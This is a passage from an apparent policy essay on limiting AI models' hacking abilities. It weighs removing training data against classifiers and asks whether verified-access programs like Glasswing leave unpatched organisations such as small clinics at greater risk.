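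Users cannot simply switch this measure off, as they can a classifier. They would have to teach the model the missing material, through further training or in the prompt. But the small fall in the score suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Greenblatt had expected this difficulty, and proposed removing biology but not cybersecurity from a model's training data. One test of one model is not enough to show how well removal works, and it might work better for biology, where dangerous tasks may depend more on specialised knowledge.

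If attackers will eventually have similar models, verified access is valuable mainly because it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic described Glasswing as a way to give defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities before malicious users had such abilities. But the fixes protect only those who install them. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for everyone else, because attackers can study it to find the vulnerability. Anthropic's September report lists racing to exploit newly patched vulnerabilities among the methods of opportunistic criminals, some of whom now use AI to work faster. A small clinic that has no access to Mythos and is slow to update its software could therefore be at greater risk after a Glasswing partner fixes a vulnerability than before anyone knew about it.
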